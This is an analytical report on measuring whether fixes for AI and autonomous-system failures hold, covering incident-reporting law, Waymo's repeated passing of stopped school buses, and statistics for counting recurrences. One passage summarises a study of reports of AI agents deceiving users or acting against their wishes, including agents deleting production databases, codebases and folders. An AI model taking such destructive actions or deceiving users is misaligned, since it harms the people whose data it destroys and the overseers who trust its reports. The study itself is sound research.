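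The article has no special rule for repeated incidents. Its closest provision is a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which can mean unlawful acts with common features that one operator commits at the same time in at least three EU countries. The deadline covers a problem that spreads across borders, but not one that returns after a fix.

Another clause could help with recurrence. Before telling the authorities about an incident, a provider must not investigate it in a way that alters the AI system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that replaces its model on the first day may stop the harm but lose the ability to replay the failure. The clause doesn't require the provider to keep the old version after telling the authorities, though investigators would need it if the failure seemed to return a year later.

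Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models agree to give the authorities an analysis of an incident's root cause. They also agree to report any connected patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. Those patterns would presumably include earlier events with the same cause, if the company recognised the connection.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop the largest models and covers only "critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A failure that injured ten people a month for a year would injure 120 people and still not meet that test. Grok's July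 posts and GPT-4o's flattery would also have been well below the threshold.

A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in plain words and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to mention earlier incidents or fixes. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether two incidents involved the same model.

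New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a critical failure of the controls on who can modify a model. That seems to describe the Grok incident in May, but the failure also had to be evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

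### How medical device law handles repeats

The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly requires a report when a causal relationship between the device and a serious incident is at least reasonably possible. Article 87 also lets a manufacturer send periodic summaries instead of separate reports when similar serious incidents occur with the same device or type of device. To do so, the manufacturer must have identified the root cause or carried out a corrective action, or the incidents must be common and well documented. The authorities must first agree on the format, content and frequency of the summaries.

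These summaries save work and keep repeats together, which makes a trend easier to see. But a manufacturer could file a new failure under an old cause, and then nobody would read a full report on it. A summary for AI systems should therefore list incidents before and after a fix separately. Otherwise, ten incidents before a software update and ten after it would look the same as twenty before it.

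Article 88 covers less serious incidents and expected side effects. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may expose people to unacceptable danger. The manufacturer must specify the expected frequency, the observation period and the statistical method in advance.

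If the manufacturer of an AI program that reads X-rays expects four minor misreadings a month, and misreadings occur independently, chance alone would produce nine or more in about 2% of months. Nine would therefore be significant at the usual 5% level. But if hospitals have doubled their use of the program, the expected number is eight, and chance would produce nine or more in about 41% of months. This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether any two misreadings had the same cause, so it can detect that a fix has stopped working before anyone knows why, but an unrelated problem can also trigger it.

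Some AI systems already come under these rules because they are medical devices. For those systems, the AI Act requires serious-incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights and leaves physical harm to device law. A faulty AI program for reading scans can therefore trigger a trend report, but a general chatbot that gives bad medical advice normally can't.

### The company with the logs has an interest in the answer

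A developer has good reason to play down a recurrence, because admitting that a fix failed can help the other side in a lawsuit and makes the developer's next promise less believable. The developer can usually find some real difference between two failures, as xAI could between a prompt and upstream code, so it can define recurrence narrowly without saying anything false.

A bounty programme, by contrast, gives a company a reason to call a failure a repeat, because the company pays less for a report if it decides that the issue is already known. The company could then tell a researcher that her attack exploits an old flaw and tell the public that the resulting failure is new. This inconsistency would be easier to notice if companies had to use the same definition of a repeat in bounty decisions and public statements.

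I think the developer should propose an answer on whether a failure has returned and show its evidence to somebody who can check it. Outsiders deciding without the developer would have to rely on the harm and the product name, and would wrongly link many failures. For Grok in July, the evidence would include the review record for the faulty update, the full instructions the model received, and the results of a replay with each suspect instruction removed. A regulator could see this evidence in confidence, since some of it would help attackers. US vehicle regulators already do something similar when they open a recall query to check whether a recall worked, but neither California's nor New York's reporting rules create an equivalent for AI models.

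## Did Waymo's school bus failure recur after the software fix?

Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses after the company had updated the software in every car, so the dangerous behaviour recurred. It is still unclear whether the failure Waymo fixed also recurred, because one of the later events seems to have had a different cause and the causes of the others aren't public.

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to wait until the signals stop. Two federal agencies are investigating Waymo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations, but cannot enforce them.

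### The failure that Waymo set out to fix

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a company files for a recall. The cars' software has features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus still had its stop signals on.

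Waymo installed the release on most of its cars in mid-September. The first event it knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past the extended stop arm. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix, which stopped the software from putting keeping out of the way ahead of remaining stationary for a bus. The same update made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

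Waymo tied 12 traffic citations to this failure, the first on 25 September and the last on 14 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the Texas school district's lawyers, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least seven of these are missing from Waymo's 12, and more are missing if any of the 12 came from another city.

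Some of the missing seven probably had another cause. The district's records of Waymo violations go back to the first week of school in August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, but the faulty release wasn't in wide use until weeks later. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. So Waymo's cars seem to have sometimes passed school buses illegally before the August release, and repairing that release would not necessarily have prevented such violations.

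Even the event that started the federal investigation may not match the failure described in the recall. On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down the other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives this as the reason for opening an investigation on 17 October. Waymo told KXAN, a Texas television station, that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car. If that is right, the car couldn't detect the signals, which is a different failure from detecting them and driving on.

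### When was the fix in place?

Any of three dates could mark the fix. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November 2025, finished on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall formally recorded the update and added no further repair. Waymo owns all 3,067 affected vehicles and had already updated them, so it had no other owners to notify and nothing left to install. News reports often mention "the November update and the December recall" as if Waymo had tried to fix the problem twice.

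The gap between the first two dates caused a dispute. On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin district that it had made "certain software updates" to improve its cars' behaviour around school buses. The district then recorded five more violations. In one, a car stopped for a crossing student, then moved off while the student was still in the road. The district's lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

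But all five incidents happened by 14 November, during the rollout, so any of those cars could still have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) gives 17 November as the date of the update and then mentions the five incidents as an objection, so most readers would wrongly assume that they happened after the update.

A rough calculation suggests that old software may not explain all five violations. If Waymo updated its cars at an even pace over the 12-day rollout, the old software was in use for the equivalent of six days across the whole fleet. The district had counted 14 violations before 5 November. Even if all 14 happened in the roughly seven weeks after the faulty release came into wide use, that is two a week. At that rate, if the fix worked perfectly, the cars still waiting for it should have committed one or two more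 violations. The chance of five or more would be about 3%.

Possible innocent explanations are that Waymo updated Austin's cars last or that some of the five had one of the older causes, but the new software may also have failed within days. Waymo ties a 14 November citation to the recalled behaviour, which implies that the car hadn't yet received the update, but the recall report doesn't give the car's software version.

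In a staged rollout, the right fix date for each car is the day that car got the update. Waymo has those dates. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, asked for the software version each car was running at the time of its incident, in enough detail to distinguish one update from the next. An earlier email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), sent on 24 November, asked Waymo whether it had developed "an appropriate software fix" and whether it planned a recall.

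### Seven more violations in Austin

If Waymo is right that it had updated every car by 17 November, any Waymo on the road after that date was running the updated software. On 1 December, a Waymo passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute while students boarded, according to the district police chief's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

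The district then offered its own buses for testing. Waymo brought two cars to a district car park in early December and spent four hours trying them against seven buses from different manufacturers, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes. The violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the next four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be slightly off.)

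Another event followed on 14 January, and by March the district had issued 25 tickets, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The last known event happened on 25 March, while children were boarding. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB added the March event to an investigation it had opened in January.

That makes seven events in Austin after the rollout, or 12 counting from 5 November. Counting from the recall date gives six, because it excludes the 1 December event.

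| What one counts, in Austin | After 5 November | After 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| A Waymo hit somebody near a stopped bus | 0 | 0 |
| A Waymo passed a stopped bus | 12 | 7 |
| …in a car that had the update | 7, plus an unknown number of the first 5 | 7 |
| …through the failure named in the recall | at least 1; up to 5 on Waymo's account | none shown |
| …after a remote worker's wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
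| …from a cause that isn't public | 6 to 10 | 6 |

There were seven or 12 recurrences under the loose standard and none yet under the strict one. The strict count is zero only because six of the seven causes are unknown, and all six could be the old failure. The table leaves out Atlanta because the dates of its violations aren't public. The number of violations there is also uncertain, since Blad gave nine in January and Reuters used six the following November.

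### The car that stopped and asked

Only one later event, on 12 January, has a public explanation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes it in detail. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, extended its two stop arms and began loading students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

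Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars when a situation is unclear. A fourth car went past before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. One more car followed it, and nobody was hurt.

This looks like a different failure from the one in the recall. Under the August release, a car could drive off because its software had calculated that the car was in the way. In this incident, the car waited for a person's answer and moved after that answer was wrong.

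It may be the same failure if the "system" includes the worker. NHTSA includes the worker, or at least the whole arrangement for remote help. Its December letter defined the system as the software, hardware, data and related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to driving it, and its first question was about the role of remote assistance. That definition is sensible because otherwise a company could hand a difficult decision from the software to a person and no longer have to count the mistakes.

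But two failures in the same system can have different causes. Engineers would correct the August failure by changing how the software ranks two goals. To prevent the January failure, Waymo might train the workers differently, show them better video, or stop a car from accepting a worker's "No" while its own sensors detect flashing red lights. The two events would pass the AI Incident Database's variant test on system and harm, but they would pass on cause only if somebody described both as "the service decided to go too early".

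Waymo's engineers could test how much the worker's answer mattered by replaying the car's recording twice, once with the answer changed to "Yes" and once with no answer. If the car stays put both times, the worker's answer set it moving. If it eventually drives off without an answer, the old failure may still be there, and the worker's mistake may only have made the car move sooner.

The November update could also be partly responsible. If it made the cars more cautious, they may have begun to request help from remote workers more often, and even a small share of wrong answers would then produce new violations. Checking this requires comparing the number of requests before and after the update, which Waymo hasn't published. When Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies in February 2026 how often remote workers step in, all seven refused to disclose the figure.

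### Are human drivers worse?

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars, and Waymo defends its record largely by comparing its cars with human drivers. The company believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. In a January statement quoted by Blad, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that the events in question involved no collisions. A spokesperson added that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks would predict, though that figure covers all driving, not just driving near buses.

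The district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, conceded that Waymo's 24 violations were a "small drop in the bucket" compared with more than 7,000 by all drivers. But he told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." About 98% of the people who got a ticket in the first semester didn't get a second, he said. Waymo kept getting tickets, even though it had paid each one on time and so knew about them.

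Neither comparison is fair as it stands. Waymo's cars committed about 0.3% of the violations, which is a lower rate than other traffic's only if they make up more than 0.3% of the traffic that meets stopped buses in Austin, and nobody has published that share. Using Pickford's 98% means comparing a whole fleet with a person who may meet a stopped bus a few times a month. If each Waymo car counted as a separate driver, most of the ticketed cars might well have only one ticket.

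Still, Pickford's comparison is more relevant to recurrence. All the cars run much the same software, so Waymo can correct them all after the first ticket, which no police force can do with human drivers. Doing better than people also wouldn't show that the fix worked, because a car could pass fewer buses than the average driver and still pass some for the reason Waymo said it had removed.

### The recall query

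On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, in its place. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing, which says NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses, "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district but treats the total as confidential. NHTSA's query could lead it to demand a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements"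 and had received no citations since March.

NHTSA's majority is based on a broad definition of an incident. In its December letter, NHTSA defined one as any allegation known to Waymo that one of its cars passed a school bus that was loading, about to load or finishing, or that had its stop arm out. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, although NHTSA separately asked Waymo for the causes, failure mechanisms and failure modes. An event like the one on 12 January would therefore count towards the majority, and so would a car driving off because of the old bug.

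Duplicates are less of a worry. NHTSA told Waymo to count several reports of the same incident separately in one set of totals, but the letter also asks for the date, time, coordinates and vehicle number for each item, which should make duplicates easy to merge.

The post-fix majority can't come from Austin's public record alone, which lists 19 events before the end of the rollout and seven after it. If NHTSA counted all 26, it must have found at least 13 more events from after the fix, in other cities or among events that led to no ticket. Waymo's own monitoring does find unticketed events, such as the one on 22 September, which no police force had cited. "No citations since March" doesn't rule out incidents since then, because a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a district that sends tickets.

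### Does "most came later" mean that the fix failed?

The period after the fix had about four times as many school weeks as the period before it. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November. NHTSA opened the query just over 50 weeks later, or about 36 weeks excluding school holidays. If the fix had no effect and nothing else had changed, about 80% of the incidents would have happened in the later period.

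A "majority" could therefore mean that weekly incidents fell or rose after the fix. If 55% of the incidents came after it, the weekly number fell by about 70%, but if 95% did, it rose almost fivefold. NHTSA presumably knows the share, but the public version of its filing doesn't give it.

The meaning of NHTSA's count also depends on the dates it covers. NHTSA's December letter asked for incidents from the three years up to 3 December 2025. If the count relied only on Waymo's answer to that letter, the later period would be just 16 days long, and it would be alarming if most of the incidents fell within it. That seems unlikely, since Austin recorded only one violation in those 16 days.

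Growth in the fleet is a weaker explanation than the total number of vehicles suggests. NHTSA estimated that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and a recall for another fault covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis the following June, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. But the query covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the 3,067 in the school bus recall. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) notes that the query covers only about three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. If NHTSA counted incidents only among the vehicles in the query, the number of cars barely changed. Those cars could still have met more school buses by driving more hours or working in new cities. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and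 the answer would show whether they did.

The Austin district's violation counts from before and after the fix are reasonably comparable, although closer scrutiny could also have raised the later ones. The district began reviewing its footage for Waymos only after the Atlanta event made the news, and its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the district also went back through the earlier footage, so the late start affected when it noticed the pattern more than how many violations it found. All 519 of its buses have cameras. Software picks out possible violations whoever is driving, and the contractor's staff and then the police check them.

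Some of the increase in NHTSA's count could be events that nobody would have noticed a year earlier. The count covers every allegation known to Waymo, and by late 2025 the company had strong reason to search its own records for incidents involving school buses.

Austin is therefore the better place to judge the fix, even though its numbers are small. The district reported about 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November. After the rollout, it recorded seven in roughly 15 school weeks to the end of March, or about one every two weeks. Unless Waymo's cars met far fewer school buses in those months, the update or another change Waymo made around the same time reduced the problem. But violations continued, so Koopman's statement in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall "failed to fully address the issue" fairly describes the behaviour, whatever the cause turns out to be.

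The months without citations since March are harder to interpret. Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, and its "significant improvements" may include later software or new instructions for remote workers. If so, the lack of citations is evidence that those changes worked, not the November 2025 update, which was followed by seven violations in four and a half months. To separate the effects of the changes, NHTSA would need to match each incident to a software version and a cause, as it asked Waymo to do for the earlier incidents. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

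## How much do loose and strict standards change the measured persistence rate?

Waymo's school bus failure in Austin recurred seven times or not at all, depending on the standard used. A researcher measuring how often AI fixes fail has to choose a standard for every fix she studies. The persistence rate is the share of fixed failure modes that recur within a stated period, and the choice of standard can easily change it fivefold.

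### One true rate, two measured ones

Suppose companies fix 1,000 failure modes and 50 of them recur within a year, so the true persistence rate, r, is 5%. The researcher's standard recognises a share s of the failure modes that recurred. It also wrongly links an unrelated later event to a share f of the failure modes that never came back. The rate she measures is

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

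A strict standard might have an s of 50% and an f of 0.5%. It finds 25 of the 50 recurrences and adds about five false ones, for a measured rate of 3.0%. A loose standard with an s of 95% and an f of 10% finds 47 or 48 of the 50 but adds 95 false ones, for a measured rate of 14.3%. Two-thirds of the recurrences counted under the loose standard never happened, because the failure modes that stayed fixed outnumber those that recurred by 19 to 1.

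These error rates are invented, since there seem to be no measurements of them for AI failures. With the same values, the two standards would give the following results at other true rates:

| True rate | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 27.0% |
| 50% | 25.3% | 52.5% |

A standard gives the correct rate only when its missed links and false links cancel out, which happens when the true rate r equals f ÷ (1 − s + f). That rate is 1% for this strict standard and 67% for the loose one. Between those rates, the strict figure is too low and the loose figure is too high. Most estimates for security patches, which run from about 1% to 12%, fall in that range.

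The errors also distort comparisons between companies. If 5% of one company's fixes fail and 10% of another's do, the measured rates are 3.0% and 5.5% under the strict standard, and 14.3% and 18.5% under the loose one. The second company's true failure rate is twice the first's, but under the loose standard it appears only about 30% higher. The strict standard gives a more accurate ratio, but it shows a gap of only 2.5 percentage points, while the loose standard shows 4.2 of the true 5.

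### Correcting a measured rate

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out how to adjust it. In the notation used here, their correction rearranges the formula above:

r = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

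The corrected rate is (2.975% − 0.5%) ÷ 49.5%, or 5%, for the strict standard and (14.25% − 10%) ÷ 85%, also 5%, for the loose one. A researcher who applies both standards to the same fixes can check her error rates by comparing the two corrected rates. If they differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the error rates is wrong.

The correction fails if s equals f, because the standard then links later events to failure modes equally often whether or not those failure modes recurred, so the measured rate contains no information about r. The correction can also give impossible rates. A measured rate of 8% under the loose standard would give a corrected rate of −2.4%, which means the sample was unlucky or f is lower than 10%.

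When true recurrences are rare, a small error in f greatly changes the estimated true rate. If the loose standard's f is 8%, the measured rate of 14.25% implies a true rate of 7.2%. If f is 12%, the same measured rate implies a true rate of 2.7%.

In a medical example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 225 pregnant people in East Africa took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%. By the paper's formula, about 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of the test's false positive rate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*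 adds that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

Anyone testing a standard for recurrences therefore needs to check many failure modes that certainly did not come back. This is easy to neglect because people naturally check the links the standard made. Even if the standard made no false links among 100 such failure modes, f could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The checked cases must also resemble the ones under study. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction, and it is probably an even larger barrier for AI incidents.

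### More later events, more false links

The value of f depends on how many later events the researcher compares with each failure mode. Suppose that each unrelated event has a 0.1% chance of a false link. With 100 later events, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

With 1,000 later events, a harm that did not recur has a 63% chance of being falsely linked to at least one of them (f). If the standard detects 95% of real recurrences (s), a researcher would measure a persistence rate of about 65% when the true rate is 5%. To keep f at 0.5% with 1,000 later events, she would need a standard that makes only one false link in 200,000 comparisons.

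The AI Incident Database's editors created 365 incidents in the nine months to July 2026. If somebody compared a failure mode that a company fixed just before that period with all 365 incidents, the chance of at least one false link at that error rate would be about 31%. *Big Data is not the New Oil* (2021), a paper on misconceptions about population data, notes that larger databases contain more pairs of records that look alike by chance, and warns against assuming that error rates from a small test will hold in a large database.

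Comparing only events that involve the same product reduces the number of comparisons, perhaps from 1,000 to 20. The benefit is smaller than that drop suggests, because unrelated failures of the same product are the most likely to be mistaken for each other.

The value of s grows too. If each recurrence has a 50% chance of meeting a strict standard, a failure that returns four times has a 94% chance of meeting it at least once. The failures that strict standards miss are therefore mostly those that come back only once or twice. For both reasons, old fixes look worse than new ones even if companies have not become any better at fixing things.

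Missed links lower the measured persistence rate further when researchers file the unrecognised recurrences as new failure modes, because the list of fixed failure modes grows once the company fixes them. Suppose 20 of 100 fixed failure modes recur and a researcher files half of the 20 as new. If the company fixes those too, the list has 110 fixed failure modes and 10 known recurrences, so the persistence rate is 9.1% instead of 20%. Most of that fall comes from the 10 missed recurrences, which alone would lower the rate to 10%. But the longer list matters more when one failure keeps returning. If a failure comes back five times, and each time the researcher files it as new and the company fixes it, it counts as six fixed failure modes with a persistence rate of zero.

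### A test with a known answer

Measuring linking errors directly requires knowing which failures share a cause. Software researchers have established this for some crashes found by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of computer-generated inputs to find ones that crash it. Thousands of inputs may trigger the same bug, so researchers use shortcuts to count "unique" crashes.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) tested two of these shortcuts on 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program from its development history and ran every input on every version. If an input stopped causing a crash in a particular version, they assigned it to the bug that version had fixed.

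| Rule for treating crashes as different bugs | Number of "bugs" |
|---|---|
| The program took a different path through its code | 57,044 |
| The last three functions on its call list differed | 595 |
| A different patch stopped the crash | 9 |

The rule based on the last three functions, known as stack hashing, overcounted the bugs by a factor of 66 and counted one bug as 362. It also counted different bugs as one, because about 16% of its fingerprints matched crashes from more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared a fingerprint with some other bug, so stack hashing would have hidden it.

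The counting method also changed the comparison between two fuzzing programs, AFL and AFLFast. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes, a difference chance could hardly explain (p was about one in ten billion). When Klees and colleagues counted bugs instead, AFLFast's lead was small and not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.066).

The experiment covers only one program, and the count of nine bugs depends partly on judgement. The researchers split one large batch of changes into five separate fixes, and they could not explain why four of the inputs had stopped causing crashes. They argue that such details could not account for an overcount this large, which seems right.

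Using patches to group crashes can hide recurrence. If an input still crashes the program after a patch, this method assigns it to a different bug. An incomplete fix would therefore appear as two bugs fixed one after the other, never as one bug that survived. The experiment measures how well a rule groups crashes, but it can't give a persistence rate.

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 test programs with 50 known bugs. In the table, purity falls when a method groups different bugs together, and inverse purity falls when it splits one bug across several groups. Both are averages across the 14 programs.

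| Method | Groups for 50 bugs | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk (stack hashing) | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
| GPTrace | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Igor | 40 | 78% | 83% |
| DeFault | 28 | 82% | 97% |

Igor's total is the closest to 50, but many of its groups are wrong. It sorted the crashes of one program with six bugs into three groups with a purity of only 33%. A total can look about right because false links and missed links offset each other, so agreement on the total is weak evidence that a linking rule works. GPTrace, the researchers' own method, uses a language model to compare crash reports and does much better on both measures. (Herter and colleagues had to write their own version of DeFault, because its code isn't public.)

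When several groupings of crashes look similarly good, GPTrace is set to use the one with the fewest groups. Its developers reason that any bug this hides will probably resurface in a later round of fixing. Having fewer groups saves programmers work, but it would mislead someone counting recurrences. If two bugs share a group and a programmer fixes one, the next crash from the other will look like a failed fix.

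Official labels can't always settle such cases. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that researchers had requested and received CVE numbers of questionable quality.

### Recounting AI incidents

No study seems to have calculated a persistence rate for AI failures under two different standards. But several have counted AI incidents again under different matching rules, and their results show how much the rule affects the count.

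*Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on X, from October 2025 to March 2026, in which AI systems seemed to deceive people or act against their wishes. It found 895 credible reports. Grouping posts with similar wording gave 809 incidents. The researchers then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the dates were close enough and the texts had something in common, which reduced the total to 690. A manual review of the larger groups raised it to 698.

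The last step changed the total by only 1%, but it raised the number of possible repeat deletions from zero to five. The software had merged six posts about Claude deleting data into one incident. The review found that they described six different events, including the loss of a database, some user accounts and a downloads folder. We probably can't tell from the posts whether any of these events shared a failure mode.

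Another correction seems to have split posts too finely. The software had merged five posts about Replit, a coding service, and the reviewers split them into five incidents. By the paper's descriptions, two of the posts are about one event (the deletion of a production database), two are about another (Replit wiping a codebase during a test), and the fifth is a round-up of several companies' failures. The database deletion also appears to be the one that Kumar and colleagues date to July 2025, but the posts about it are from October and December. Someone using the post dates could therefore count a single deletion in July as two later ones.

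False links can merge separate incidents when they form chains. In a much larger project, *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used software to judge whether pairs of reports, from a set of 264,776 news reports, described the same AI incident. In a preliminary trial, they grouped reports A, B and C as one incident if A matched B and B matched C, even if A did not match C. This produced a single "incident" with more than 260,000 reports. When they instead required every report in a group to match every other, they got 54,386 incidents.

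The stricter rule, which requires every pair of reports in a group to match, makes the opposite error by splitting single incidents into several groups. On test data with 351 known incidents, it produced 476 groups, or 36% too many. A surplus group could be miscounted as a recurrence if its earliest report appeared after a fix. Only about half of the matches the software predicted in the test were correct, but the stricter rule kept most of those errors from spreading.

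Allmendinger and colleagues varied how closely two records must agree, although they matched incidents to companies' financial filings and not to earlier incidents. They asked whether a company had ever disclosed the kind of risk behind each of 1,901 AI incidents:

| What counts as a match | All incidents with no match | System failures | Harms to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same one of 24 risk types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
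| Same one of 7 broad domains | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Moving from 24 types to seven domains made no difference for system failures, but it cut the unmatched share for harms to society by 40 percentage points. The broad domains combine those harms with others that companies do disclose, such as false information from chatbots. A looser rule for counting recurrences could have an equally uneven effect, raising the measured persistence rate for some kinds of failure but not for others. A ranking of the hardest failures to fix might then depend mainly on how broad the categories are.

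### Comparing rates before and after a fix

A persistence rate counts a failure that returns once in a million conversations the same as one that returns every day. The rate ratio distinguishes them by dividing the number of failures per unit of exposure after the fix by the same figure from before the fix. It equals 1 minus the fix's effectiveness.

Suppose a large shop's chatbot gave 40 customers the wrong returns policy in 100,000 conversations before a fix, and 20 in 200,000 afterwards. The rate fell from 0.4 to 0.1 per 1,000 conversations, so the ratio is 0.25. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from dividing and multiplying the ratio by

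e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ events before + 1 ÷ events after))

Here the factor is 1.71 and the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.43, so the fix removed between 57% and 85% of the failures. It would still appear as a failed fix in a table of persistence rates, because the failure recurred 20 times.

With a tenth as many events, 4 before and 2 after, the ratio would still be 0.25, but the interval would run from 0.05 to 1.4. A fix that did nothing would produce a split at least this favourable about 10% of the time. If there are no events after the fix, the formula doesn't work, and the rule of three gives an upper limit for the later rate instead. For Waymo in Austin, violations fell from 19 in about 13 school weeks to 7 in about 15, which gives an interval of 24% to 87% for the reduction, assuming school weeks are a fair measure of exposure.

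A strict standard can miss many failures without changing the measured ratio. If it recognises half of the chatbot's failures in both periods, it counts 20 before the fix and 10 after, and the ratio of the failure rates is still 0.25, though with a wider interval. False links are more harmful because they change the ratio itself. If unrelated faults cause another 0.05 wrong answers per 1,000 conversations in both periods, and a loose standard includes them all, it counts 45 before and 30 after. The ratio rises to 0.33, which makes the fix look less effective than it was.

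The same standard must apply before and after the fix. If the shop's engineers traced only half of the failures before the fix but checked every complaint carefully afterward, they would count 20 events in each period. The ratio would be 0.5, and half of the failures counted after the fix would be there only because the engineers checked more carefully.

Changes in reporting distort the ratio in the same way. If publicity triples the share of failures that people report, the shop's ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

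*Scheming in the wild* tried to account for growing interest in AI misbehavior by comparing its incident count with the broader pool of posts on the subject. The incident count was 4.9 times as high in the last month as in the first, while the pool of posts grew only by a factor of 1.7, so interest can't easily explain the whole increase. But the study had no data on how much people were using AI agents, so its results don't show whether the agents had become more likely to misbehave.

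*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends comparing two periods because a constant bias cancels out. When exposure is not known exactly, it suggests giving each estimate a factor by which it could be too high or too low. If the shop knew its numbers of conversations only to within a factor of two, the interval would widen to between 0.08 and 0.76, and the fix would still clearly have helped. When plausible estimates differ more than a hundredfold, it recommends giving no answer.

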